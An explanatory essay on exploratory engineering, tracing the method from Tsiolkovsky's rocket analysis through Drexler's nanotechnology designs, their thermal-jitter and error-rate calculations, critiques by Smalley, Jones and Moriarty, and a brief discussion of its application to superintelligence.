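# Exploratory engineering: a method from nanotechnology and its use in analysing superintelligence

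## What is exploratory engineering, and what can it prove?

Exploratory engineering uses only well-tested physics to design and analyse systems that nobody can yet build, in order to find out what they could do. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, named the practice and also called it "theoretical applied science". He used it to argue for molecular nanotechnology, a form of manufacturing he proposed in which machines would place reactive molecules with atomic precision. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted the method for arguments about machines that would far outthink people.

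The standard example is older than the name. A schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), asked how anyone could send instruments, or a person, beyond the atmosphere. He first disposed of the rivals to the rocket. A small balloon carrying one kilogram to a height of 27 kilometres would need a skin one-fifth the weight of cigarette paper. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower, if it threw a shell to 300 kilometres, would make everything inside the shell weigh about a thousand times more than normal during the firing. Then he turned to the rocket and derived its final speed from the conservation of momentum:

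V = u × ln(1 + m)

Here u is the speed at which the exhaust leaves the rocket, and m is the mass of the propellant divided by the mass of everything else. Gravity and air resistance come in later as corrections. Because of the logarithm, the rocket's speed increases slowly as m grows, but without limit.

To estimate the exhaust speed, u, he had to choose a fuel. He searched chemistry books for the reaction that gave the most heat per kilogram, and settled on hydrogen burning in oxygen (Sloop, 1978, *Liquid Hydrogen as a Propulsion Fuel, 1945-1959*). If all of that heat became motion, the exhaust would leave at 5,700 metres per second. A rocket carrying three times its empty mass in propellant would then come close to the speed of a satellite, and one carrying six times its empty mass would come close to the speed needed to escape the Earth.

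Nobody in 1903 could have built the rocket Tsiolkovsky described. He suggested cooling the exhaust tube with circulating liquid metal and lining it with carbon or tungsten, but left these questions open and wrote that the problem needed a thousand times more work than he had put in. He never attempted an experiment. *Pioneers of Rocket Technology* (1965) dates the first artificial satellite to 4 October 1957, fifty-four years after the paper. In a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler describes the gap as one of fabrication, since people understood the physics of rocket propulsion well but lacked the metalworking and engineering skill to make large aerospace vehicles.

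### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose a design worked out within known physics reaches some level of performance p, such as a speed, a strength or a number of calculations per second. The best possible design must perform at least that well, so p is a lower bound on the best possible performance. In symbols, let f(d) be the performance of a design d, and let p* be the best performance of any design that physical law allows. A single d with f(d) ≥ p is enough to prove that p* ≥ p, but how far p* exceeds p remains unknown.

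Proving an upper bound, a level that no system can exceed, requires a different kind of argument. To show that p* ≤ q, one has to show that f(d) ≤ q for every design d, including designs nobody has thought of. Examples alone cannot show this, so the argument needs a law that applies to every device, such as the conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics.

Tsiolkovsky's paper contains both kinds of bound and slightly confuses them. The exhaust speed of 5,700 metres per second is an upper bound. No engine that burns hydrogen in oxygen can exceed it, because the reaction does not release enough energy. But he then used this figure to argue for what a rocket could achieve, which requires a lower bound, an exhaust speed that some engine would surely reach. He admitted that his energy figure was somewhat exaggerated. If an engine wasted half the energy, the exhaust speed would fall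 to about 4,000 metres per second, and the propellant needed for satellite speed would rise from three times the rocket's mass to about six. Gravity causes a further loss, which he also calculated. An engine that pushes no harder than the rocket's own weight leaves it hovering until the fuel runs out. His conclusion still holds because more fuel can make up for these losses, at least until the tanks themselves grow too heavy. He was right that a rocket could reach orbit, although the launchers that did so dropped spent parts on the way up, which his 1903 design did not.

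Drexler set out the general logic of exploratory engineering in an appendix on method in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on nanotechnology that grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). The book's table of contents lists "Establishing upper vs. lower bounds" as the first of the appendix's basic issues. Phoenix (2004), in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes Drexler's aim for the method as being "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices."

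Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, describe the subject more loosely, as the study of the "ultimate limits" of devices not yet engineered. Readers who take this to mean a search for upper bounds will expect too much, because a design for a computer that runs a million times faster than a brain would not rule out one that runs a billion times faster.

An existence proof is a quicker way to establish a lower bound because it needs no design. It is a working example that shows something is physically possible. Living cells are full of molecular machines, so molecular machines can exist. But cells show only that what cells do is possible, and calculation has to support any claim that goes further. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* explains that Drexler's early case relied on biology, and that his later book added arguments from physical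 law and known chemistry about machines that biology never made.

### What makes a result sound

A lower bound is only as reliable as the analysis behind it, which starts with a choice of scientific laws. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, which defends Drexler's approach, Szabo (1994) requires these laws to be mature, meaning that experiment has confirmed them so thoroughly that new discoveries would not invalidate a design based on them. For example, relativity corrected Newton's laws, but bridges designed using those laws remained safe.

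Szabo gives two examples of what the method excludes. One is designing wormholes, because the physical theory is too new. The other is predicting a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, which is more instructive because weather is an ordinary subject. Scientists in the 1960s had no demonstrated theory that predicted weather far ahead, and they still had none when Szabo wrote. Anyone who promised such forecasts was therefore betting that scientists would find one. That bet may be reasonable, but careful engineering doesn't make it safer.

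Drexler's appendix adds two filters, which Phoenix quotes. The first rejects every device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The second, stricter filter rejects any proposal without adequate support, such as a device that needs a material stronger than any known or described by accepted physical models. The stricter filter will reject some things that are possible, but this is the right way to err when setting a lower bound, because a bound set too low is still true.

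The design must also be specific enough to calculate, but it only needs the details that the conclusion depends on. The appendix covers these points under "Physical specification" and "Confidence despite reduced detail". A rocket's final speed depends on its exhaust speed and the ratio of masses, so an analyst can leave out the valves and seats. The weakest point in Tsiolkovsky's case was the exhaust tube, which had to survive the heat for the rocket to reach its speed. He offered suggestions for this but no calculation.

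In return, the analyst is free to choose whatever is easiest to analyse. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, explains why his designs use stiff frameworks of strongly bonded atoms. Proteins hold their shape through a delicate balance of small energies, so a slight error in a model of those energies can make it predict the wrong shape. The same error barely changes the predicted shape of a stiff framework. Drexler could therefore model the stiff parts with more confidence than the floppy ones that chemists know how to make, though he acknowledges that the stiff structures will be among the hardest to synthesise. Unlike an ordinary engineer, who picks parts that a supplier can deliver, he gave up ease of manufacture for parts he could analyse reliably.

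Exploratory engineering also uses design margins, which are slack that keeps a design working when the estimates behind it are somewhat wrong. If a strut must bear one unit of load and the analyst's best estimate of its strength is five, the strut will hold even if that estimate is nearly five times too high. Margins matter more the more parts a design has. If a machine needs all of its thousand parts to work, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the whole machine has only about a 37 per cent chance. To be confident that the machine will work, the analyst needs margins wide enough to make each part very unlikely to fail, or spare parts that take over when one does.

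Margins cannot make up for an effect that the analyst left out. A strut five times as strong as it needs to be still fails if it corrodes and nobody considered corrosion. Such omissions are hard to spot by checking the calculation, since every number in it may be correct. This is the main reason to prefer simple designs and familiar physics, because people have had time to learn what usually goes wrong with them.

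### Possible is not the same as soon

Arguments about future technology tend to run four claims together:

- Known physics permits the thing.
- A particular design for it would work, if somebody built it.
- A route leads from present tools to the finished device.
- It will come soon.

Exploratory engineering supports claims about physics and about how a design would work. Szabo insists that the point is only whether nanotechnology *can* happen, not whether it *will*.

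When no known law seems to forbid a thing, the reason may be only that nobody has looked hard enough for the obstacle. A worked design is much stronger evidence that the thing is possible, because the analyst has had to quantify the forces, heat and errors and has found that they fit together. A sound design therefore shows that physics permits the thing, though physics can also permit things for which nobody has a sound design.

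Showing that a design would work also doesn't show how to reach the point of building it. Drexler's appendix treats "Product manufacturability" and "Product performance" under separate headings, and *Nanosystems* leaves the path to its final part, which works backwards from the advanced factory through simpler and softer systems towards the chemistry available at the time. Each stage on such a path could be called an exploratory design, but it has to be something that the previous stage's tools can make. It is therefore harder to be confident about the path than about the final design, because the designer is no longer free to choose whatever is easiest to analyse.

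Tsiolkovsky's work shows the difference between the two questions. His equation has needed no revision, but he kept changing his mind about whether hydrogen was a practical fuel. In 1903 he wrote that liquefying hydrogen was not especially difficult. By 1911, as Sloop recounts, he was calling it difficult, and the year before he died he judged hydrogen unsuitable because it had low density and was hard to store. That last judgement was also wrong, as engineers have since flown hydrogen in the upper stages of many rockets.

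Drexler did not always keep to the modest version either. The first chapter of his book lists devices and capabilities that "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable" (quoted in Rintamaki 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*). Calling them "practically realizable" claims that there is a way to get to them, which a lower bound on performance does not establish. Rintamaki also points, though, to a passage in the preface that separates what "will be" from what "would be".

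Exploratory engineering is least useful for predicting when a technology will arrive. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physical law allows full nanotechnology and admires the engineering, but objects to the expectation that it will come soon. He argues that Drexler's conclusions are just as consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or ten times more slowly for millennia, before it reaches the limits the designs describe. Some feasible things may never be built. A 2013 review on the website Fourmilab gives the example of a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, which engineers could surely build with unlimited money and a few decades, but which nobody plans to pay for.

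The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, goes further. It holds that commercial and military competition will push important technologies to the limits of physical law, though nobody can confidently predict how, when or at what cost. This may be right, but the premise about competition is social theory and has none of the backing that the physics has. Szabo was more careful and used a separate tool for such questions. He wrote "exploratory business plans", spreadsheets of costs and cash flows for ventures such as gold mining on Mars. He openly described their assumptions as untrue at the time, and used the plans to explore which steps towards a distant technology might pay for themselves.

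### How it differs from science and from ordinary engineering

Scientists study existing things to find the laws behind them, and a good experiment can prove them wrong. Engineers take the laws as given and build something, which either works or doesn't. Exploratory engineers have no new law to test and no device to switch on. In a passage that Futurismic reproduces, Drexler compares their work to conceptual design, the first phase of an ordinary engineering project, but says that it serves a different purpose. An ordinary project develops the concept into drawings, prototypes and a product, while exploratory engineering ends with the concept itself, once somebody has checked it.

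Drexler worked this way before he turned to nanotechnology. The historian Patrick McCray traces the approach to Drexler's studies at MIT of solar sails, large reflective sheets that sunlight would push through space. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) reports that Drexler made small pieces of the sails' metal film in a laboratory to strengthen his case. The method can therefore include experiments on parts of a design, where they are available, while the whole design stays on paper.

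Phoenix, who was then research director of a group promoting Drexler's ideas, proposes a rule for judging a result when there is no device to test. Scientists may check the work for specific errors. If they find none, they need not endorse it, but they should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. He is right that a vague dismissal does not refute a design, but his rule is too generous to the designer because it leaves the whole search for errors to critics. A long calculation may contain no *identified* error simply because few people have examined it, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the omitted effects described above. A more sensible rule would let confidence in a design grow with the amount of competent scrutiny it has survived. Judging whether Drexler's nanotechnology has had enough scrutiny requires looking at the record of how it has been examined.

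Szabo argues that theoretical computer science is a special case of exploratory engineering and its first major academic form. It starts from an abstract machine, works out what is easy, hard or impossible for it, and leaves others to build it. Two examples from Muehlhauser and Hibbard fit this description. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone worked out how to build them, and researchers have been devising algorithms for quantum computers since the 1980s, well ahead of the hardware. Bounds also work the same way in both fields. One procedure that sorts a list in a given number of steps shows that sorting needs no more than that, while a proof that nothing faster exists has to cover every possible procedure.

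Exploratory engineering cannot offer the certainty of Turing's results, which follow from a definition and need only a correct proof. A design for a molecular bearing depends as well on how closely a model matches real atoms, and that match cannot be proved. Computer scientists also prove many impossibility results, which Drexler's method was never meant to supply.

Drexler claims in *Nanosystems*, in a passage that Muehlhauser and Hibbard quote, that exploratory engineering can reveal unexpected rewards in particular lines of research and so help people spend research money better. Muehlhauser and Hibbard add that the early theorists of spaceflight made the first spacecraft possible. This is doubtful for Tsiolkovsky, the most famous of them. The editors who introduce NASA's translation of his paper judge that it had minimal effect on rocket research around the world, because hardly anyone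 outside Russia could read it until much later. Although his conclusions were correct, others had to rediscover them.

### Superintelligence and learned systems

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. People who worry about such a machine want to know what it could do at a minimum: how fast its hardware could run, what it could invent, and how it would behave towards the people around it. These seem to be questions about lower bounds, which is why exploratory engineering appealed to these people.

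But the rocket and the molecular bearing are designed systems. Their designers chose each part, know its properties and can calculate from them what the whole will do. A learned system is an AI system that gets its abilities from training on data or rewards rather than from rules its makers wrote. The makers choose the overall structure and the training procedure, and training sets the many numbers that determine what the system does. Nobody chose those numbers to be easy to analyse, and nobody can say what margin each one has. Muehlhauser and Hibbard expected that future AI systems would have to learn their own models of the world, and proposed reasoning from the mathematical form of whole classes of agents instead of from parts. They acknowledged that this stretched the concept somewhat beyond Drexler's original definition.

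## How does an exploratory-engineering calculation work?

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler works upwards from single atoms to a desktop factory, and each stage uses numbers from the stage before. Much of the calculation depends on whether a mechanical arm can hold a reactive molecule steadily enough to bond it in the right place at room temperature. Drexler uses the term mechanosynthesis for chemistry in which a machine guides molecules into contact. Everything warm vibrates, and at the scale of atoms the vibration might make the arm miss.

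Chemists usually avoid the aiming problem by letting molecules collide at random in a solution, but they lose product at every step. A 1995 paper reprinted in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* gives the example of 200 successive steps, each with a yield of 90 per cent, which would turn a tonne of starting material into less than a thousandth of a gram of product. Building a machine with millions of atoms in set positions therefore requires steps that almost never fail.

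### How far the arm shakes

For small movements, the arm behaves like a spring. If its tip moves sideways by a distance x, the arm pushes back with a force k_s·x, where k_s is its stiffness in newtons per metre (N/m). Moving the tip that far takes an energy of ½·k_s·x². Statistical mechanics says that heat will supply an energy E with a likelihood proportional to exp(−E / k_B·T), where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The position of the tip therefore follows a bell curve, whose standard deviation is

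σ = √(k_B·T / k_s)

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, k_B·T is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m has a σ of 0.02 nanometres (nm), about an eighth the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

The typical shake is small, but reliability depends on the rare large ones. Suppose an error occurs when the tip strays at least 0.1 nm in either direction along one line. At a stiffness of 10 N/m, that distance is 4.9 standard deviations, and the chance of finding the tip that far out at any instant is about nine in ten million. An arm that placed a million molecules a second, with one chance of error per placement, would make about one error a second. At 20 N/m, the chance falls to about four in a trillion, or one error every three days. Doubling the stiffness reduces the jitter by less than a third, but it makes errors more than 200,000 times rarer because the chance of a large displacement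 falls roughly exponentially with stiffness.

A limit of 0.1 nm is stricter than the chemistry often requires, since a slightly misplaced molecule may still react with the intended atom. Drexler instead asks how likely the tip is to be at the neighbouring reaction site, compared with the intended one. On a common diamond surface the two sites are 0.25 nm apart. He finds that any stiffness above 5 N/m keeps this ratio below one in 10¹⁵. The same formula gives the following figures at 300 kelvin:

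| Stiffness | Jitter σ | Chance of being at least 0.1 nm off | Likelihood of being at a site 0.25 nm away, relative to the intended site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 5 in 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 9 in 10 million | 2 × 10⁻³³ |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 4 in a trillion | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |

A figure such as 10⁻³³ in the last column means only that jitter will not cause the errors, and that the analyst should look for other causes. The column does not give the error rate of a real machine.

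The calculation must also show that an arm can be this stiff. A cube of diamond one nanometre across has a stiffness of about 500 N/m against shearing, and a single bond between carbon atoms resists bending with about 30 N/m. Drexler concludes that positioning mechanisms stiffer than 10 N/m are feasible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that could copy themselves, describes his arm design as 100 nm long and 30 nm thick, with about four million atoms in 49 parts. The arm is stubby because a rod's resistance to bending rises with the fourth power of its width and falls with the cube of its length. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives a jitter of about 0.10 nm for a diamond-like rod 10 nm long and 0.3 nm wide, but only 0.01 nm for one of the same length that is 1 nm wide.

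Freitas and Merkle point out that everything in the mechanical loop from the tool tip round to the workpiece has to be stiff, not just the arm. Drexler's tool for pulling hydrogen atoms off a surface is long and thin, and he estimated its sideways stiffness at only about 6 N/m. If an arm of 20 N/m holds this tool, the two act like springs joined end to end, with a combined stiffness of 1 / (1/20 + 1/6), or 4.6 N/m, just short of the 5 N/m that Drexler asks for. He proposed bracing the base of the tool, which raised its estimated stiffness to 65 N/m and would bring the combination to about 15 N/m. A flexible workpiece or a loose support would lower the stiffness of the loop again.

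### What a margin buys

An arm of 10 N/m is twice as stiff as Drexler's criterion requires. If its true stiffness is only half the calculated value, jitter will still send the tip to the wrong site less than once in 10¹⁵ times. The same mistake in an arm designed for exactly 5 N/m would raise its error rate from 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁹, an increase of more than a hundred million times. Margins therefore matter most in exponential calculations, where a small error in the input can otherwise ruin the result.

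Drexler's 2013 account of the physics gives a rule of thumb for thermal failures of all kinds, such as a gear tooth slipping or a part popping out of place. The energy barrier that blocks the unwanted change should typically exceed 50 k_B·T. The barrier needs to be this high because atoms vibrate roughly 10¹³ times a second, and each vibration is a chance to cross it. At 50 k_B·T the chance per attempt is about 2 × 10⁻²², so a crossing happens about once in 16 years. At 40 k_B·T it happens every six or seven hours, and at 60 k_B·T about once in 360,000 years.

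These figures also show that 50 k_B·T is a minimum. A machine with a million weak points, each protected by a barrier of this height, would have a failure about every nine minutes. Its designer would need higher barriers, or parts that can fail without stopping the machine. For the arm, moving the tip 0.25 nm should therefore take at least 50 k_B·T, which requires a stiffness of at least 6.6 N/m. At 10 N/m, it takes 75 k_B·T.

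### Stiff parts are easier to predict

Drexler preferred stiff frameworks to proteins because errors in a model affect their predicted positions less. By the spring formula, the error in a part's predicted position equals the error in the force divided by the stiffness with which the part is held. An error of ten trillionths of a newton shifts the predicted position by a thousandth of a nanometre if the stiffness is 10 N/m, which hardly matters, but by a whole nanometre if the part is floppy, with a stiffness of 0.01 N/m.

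A stiff arm also makes the chemistry easier to predict. Molecules in a solution can meet at any angle, so a chemist has to consider every way they might react. An arm brings them together in one orientation, which leaves fewer possibilities to calculate. Drexler argues that this restriction, combined with choosing favourable, well-understood reactions, greatly improves the predictions of density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons behave in molecules.

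Drexler and Pamlin (2013) acknowledge in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* that only more advanced tools could make these structures. Drexler's choice makes the calculation more reliable, but it also delays the test that would show how reliable it is.

### From parts to a factory

Drexler and Pamlin derive lower bounds on a system's performance from lower bounds on the performance of its components. Once an analyst has shown that a gear can carry a given load at a given speed with a given friction loss, the arm's designer can use those figures and ignore the gear's individual atoms. Bearings, gears and drives combine into arms in this way, and arms into production lines. The book also combines sliding rods into a mechanical computer. Drexler treated the arm's parts as blocks of solid material, with corrections for their surfaces, instead of placing its four million atoms one by one. He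 calls this approach a bounded continuum model.

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* calculates that one arm, even at a million atoms a second, would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. A factory therefore needs enormous numbers of arms, and the 1995 paper in *Engines of Creation* explains why small arms are so productive. An arm one ten-millionth the length of another can move at the same speed, so it completes each motion in a ten-millionth of the time. If 10²¹ such arms replace a one-metre arm of the same total mass, they handle ten million times as much material per second. Drexler warns that his example is not a complete system, because it leaves out transport, power, cooling and control.

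The factory in *Nanosystems*, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, has ten stages. It takes in small organic molecules dissolved in a liquid, then sorts and orients them. Mills, which are belts and rollers that repeat a single operation, join the molecules into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. In a process called convergent assembly, arms assemble these blocks into larger ones, and larger arms assemble those, until the last stage delivers an object of about a kilogram. The larger machines work more slowly but handle heavier parts, so every stage can pass on the same mass per second.

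Heat is simple to add up. Rintamaki reports the book's total for a one-kilogram factory, which makes a kilogram of product in about an hour and gives off 1.1 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater. Over the hour this comes to four million joules, or about 19 k_B·T per atom if the product is carbon. That loss is plausible for a chemical process, and the factory could stay cool, provided that the designer has not missed a large source of friction.

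Errors also accumulate. Suppose that each operation places one atom and misplaces it once in 10¹⁵ times. A diamond block a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 180 billion atoms, so roughly one block in 6,000 would have an atom out of place. A kilogram of product contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so about 50 billion would be misplaced. In a popular description that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler gave an error rate of one in a trillion and said that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". At that rate, a kilogram would have about 50 trillion misplaced atoms. Such a small proportion would do little harm to a beam, but one misplaced atom could jam a small gear.

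The designer must therefore stop errors at one level from causing failures at the next. *Nanosystems* has sections on mechanisms that shut down when they fail, and on redundancy. If one block in 6,000 is faulty and faults occur independently, both copies of a duplicated block will be faulty only about once in 30 million cases. Rintamaki objects that Drexler assumes failures are quick and easy to detect, which may hold for a few atoms but not for slow damage in a large system. Spare parts help only if the factory can detect that the first part has failed, or if the design can work without detecting the failure.

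A smaller machine can tolerate much less accuracy. Drexler's minimal assembler, a simpler device for the early stages of development, has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Freitas and Merkle give its acceptable error rate as one in 100 million. If building it takes one operation per atom, about one copy in five or six would have a flaw.

The first page of *Nanosystems* lists the results, which Rintamaki reproduces. The main claims about manufacturing are:

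- machines can position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nm;
- each device can carry out more than a million operations a second;
- a system can assemble a kilogram of objects in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours;
- production systems can double the stock of capital equipment in the same time.

The 0.1 nm claim fits the jitter calculation, because it is about five standard deviations at 10 N/m. The claimed 10,000 seconds is nearly three times the hour that the detailed design takes. The last claim follows if the factory can make all of its own parts. These claims do not imply that the factory could make any possible object, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that his proposal does not include such a universal assembler. The 1995 paper's clearest lower bounds are for stable, strongly bonded solids, and it describes the limits for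 soft things such as gels as hard to define.

### Textbook physics and approximate chemistry

The jitter formula is textbook physics. It ignores quantum effects, but in a fuller treatment Drexler finds that these change the mean square jitter by only a few per cent for nanometre-sized objects at room temperature. The stiffness of diamond has been measured, and the rule that small machines work faster follows from elementary mechanics. A physicist who accepts the stiffness figures for an arm, its tool and its workpiece has little basis for disputing how much they will shake.

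Calculations about the shapes and stiffnesses of particular parts are less certain. Drexler relied on molecular mechanics, which treats a molecule as balls joined by springs. The method works well for a stable structure near its resting shape, but it cannot describe bonds forming or breaking. Rintamaki also distrusts the bounded continuum models, because surfaces behave differently from solid material and a part a few atoms thick is nearly all surface.

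Modelling the reactions themselves requires quantum mechanics, and nobody can solve its equations exactly for systems of this size. Rintamaki gives the example of 300 atoms, for which a grid with only ten points per coordinate would have 10⁹⁰⁰ points. Chemists therefore use approximations, which Rintamaki trusts more for ruling designs out than for confirming them.

These approximations matter because the jitter calculation covers only one way for a step to fail. The tool must also leave its atom on the workpiece. For the atom to stay on the tool no more than once in 10¹⁵ attempts, its bond to the workpiece must be stronger than its bond to the tool by about 35 k_B·T. The failure rate depends exponentially on energy, as before, but the energy is now the difference between two approximate results of quantum chemistry. An error of 5 k_B·T would change the failure rate about 150-fold. A designer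 can choose a reaction with a larger energy difference than needed, but must also anticipate other failures, such as the tool bonding to the surface or nearby atoms rearranging. In his 1995 paper, Drexler carefully calls errors of position "the chief identified cause of defects". The figure of one in 10¹⁵ is therefore the rate of positioning errors, and it is the error rate of the whole step only if every other kind of failure is even rarer.

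Friction lies somewhere between the two. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, thinks that supporters seriously underestimate the problems surface forces and random thermal motion will cause, and Rintamaki considers friction a bigger worry than jitter. But where friction is proportional to speed, the heat it produces each second is proportional to the square of the speed. If such friction turned out to be ten times worse than Drexler calculated, running the machinery at about a third of the speed would bring the heat back to the level he calculated, and the kilogram would take about three hours instead of one. Slowing down does not help if a reaction yields the wrong product, and the designer then has to find a different reaction.

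## How well has the method done in nanotechnology?

Defenders of exploratory engineering often point to its past successes. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite spaceflight, Turing's computing machines and quantum computing, and Drexler has compared his own work to physicists' calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. In all these cases the theory came before the hardware. But a list of successes doesn't show how many similar analyses failed. *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004), a study of how nanotechnologists talk about the past and the future, argues that such talk helps a new field recruit people and institutions, which is different from testing a method.

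Failed exploratory designs are easy to find. In 1670 Francesco Lana de Terzi, an Italian Jesuit, designed a flying ship that would hang from large, airless copper spheres. He reasoned correctly from Archimedes' principle that a thin enough sphere would weigh less than the air it displaced. He also foresaw the objection that the atmosphere would crush the spheres, and answered that the air would press on them equally from every side. But a copper shell light enough to float buckles at about a three-hundredth of atmospheric pressure, whatever its size, and even a shell of solid diamond would be five or six times too weak. Lana could not have known this, because engineers did not work out how thin spheres buckle until the twentieth century.

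In 1960 the American physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up the thin hydrogen between the stars and fuse it for thrust. His mechanics were sound, but he had no design for the reactor. Ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that the Sun's core gives off less heat per kilogram than a human body does.

Of the successes that the method's advocates like to cite, only spaceflight closely resembles Drexler's project. Turing's results were mathematical proofs. Quantum computing is more like Drexler's project than Turing's work is, but its early theorists left out a way to handle noise. Sceptics objected that noise would ruin any long calculation, and the theorists answered in the mid-1990s with error-correcting codes. Nobody has yet built a machine large enough to run the most famous quantum algorithms on problems of practical size.

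### Smalley's fingers

The best-known attack on Drexler's designs came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that molecular assemblers (Drexler's early name for machines that build by positioning molecules) were physically impossible. Many atoms move at once in a chemical reaction, so Smalley thought an assembler would need a finger to control each one. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not all fit in a space one nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would often bond to the finger carrying it, which then could not release it.

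The two men then argued by letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would guide whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else needs to hold them. He and his colleagues had already pointed out that the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in cells, has neither problem.

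Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but asked where the water would come from. He said that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that living things cannot make crystals of silicon, steel or titanium. Drexler believed that equally subtle chemistry could happen on dry surfaces in a vacuum. He argued that positioning the molecules prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart, and that atoms fixed beside the reaction site can imitate the effects of a solvent. Smalley answered in his last letter that a robot arm pushing molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but not the intended one. He expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "very, very short".

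To show that assemblers were impossible, Smalley needed an argument that covered every possible tool, but his covered only tools with fingers. His remark about the short list was a much stronger objection. Drexler advised changing the conditions or choosing another target when a reaction yields the wrong product. This is reasonable because a lower bound requires only one set of reactions that works, but that set has to be large enough to build the factory's own parts. Rintamaki describes a 2008 theoretical study that proposed a minimal set of tools for building diamond, and reports that no published experiments had directly followed it up by 2024.

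### What cells prove

Richard Jones made a more careful objection at a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, which Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, recorded. He accepted cells as an existence proof for molecular machines, but denied that they prove anything about machines like Drexler's, because cells work on a different principle. In ordinary machinery, force equals mass times acceleration. A protein in a cell meets so much drag from the surrounding water that its inertia hardly matters, and water molecules bombard it constantly. Jones summarised its motion as

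F = γ × v + R(t)

where F is the force, γ is a friction coefficient, v is the speed and R(t) is a random force that changes from moment to moment. Cells exploit this random force. The proteins in muscle change shape because water molecules hit them, and the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, ATP synthase, converts energy with an efficiency above 95 per cent. Drexler's stiff parts are meant to resist the same random motion. Cells therefore prove the point only for soft machines that use it.

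John Storrs Hall, then chief scientist at the nanotechnology company Nanorex, drew the opposite lesson from biology. He said that cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but bacteria do have propellers, and ATP synthase contains a motor and a shaft that transmits torque. He inferred that physics at the molecular scale favours mechanical engineering. His examples show that rotating parts work at that scale, but those parts are soft and operate in water, so the examples do not rebut Jones's argument.

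Jones limited his claim to machines surrounded by water at room temperature, whereas Drexler's factory would keep its working parts in a vacuum. The objection therefore removes one support for Drexler's design without showing that the design would fail. Jones also grants, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. He objects that many vital components remain "black boxes", parts with a stated function but no worked-out interior. Bussard's reactor was one such part. If a system cannot run without a part like this, calculations for all the other parts do not establish a lower bound for the whole system.

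### Phoenix and Moriarty

Around the same time, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, debated the chemistry with Chris Phoenix in a series of letters. Phoenix argued that for many applications the choice of chemistry matters less than the ability to do engineering design. Moriarty replied, in comments below Jones's article, that the individual reactions are the "machine language" of the whole technology, and that a vision built on them is not feasible if the chemistry has severe problems.

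Moriarty was particularly concerned about surfaces. Atoms at the surface of a crystal have unused bonds, so they tend to shift and pair up with their neighbours. A tool that removes one atom may therefore cause others to move. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen well in concentrating on diamond, because diamond capped with hydrogen is one of the few surfaces where the atoms stay in their regular places with no unused bonds. But he expected similar difficulties in every system anyone proposed.

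Moriarty also cast doubt on Drexler's claim to Smalley that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". He believed that he and Jones were among the few physicists who had taken the time to read it. Nobody had yet carried out a reaction of the kind the book describes, and he knew of no group that was trying. The book had survived its first decade largely because few competent people had looked for mistakes in it. Moriarty later won a British research grant to try some of the chemistry himself.

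### The 2006 review

The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an official opinion on self-assembly, in which molecules fall into place by themselves. The committee that responded chose to consider Drexler's kind of manufacturing as well. In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a review of the government's nanotechnology programme, the committee found the idea difficult to evaluate because experimenters had not demonstrated many of its key concepts. It placed Drexler's work in the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's and as studies of space elevators, which are cables to orbit that depend on a material nobody can yet make.

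The committee concluded that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". This conclusion bears on Drexler's figures even if he meant them only as minimums, because a valid lower bound reliably predicts that a machine of this design would make no more than a certain number of errors. If the committee had accepted the figures as minimums, it could have written that systems at least this good are possible. Instead, it wrote that the quality of the products could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence. Open Philanthropy points out that the committee also did not identify any specific flaw in the calculations. The lower bound was therefore neither established nor refuted in 2006.

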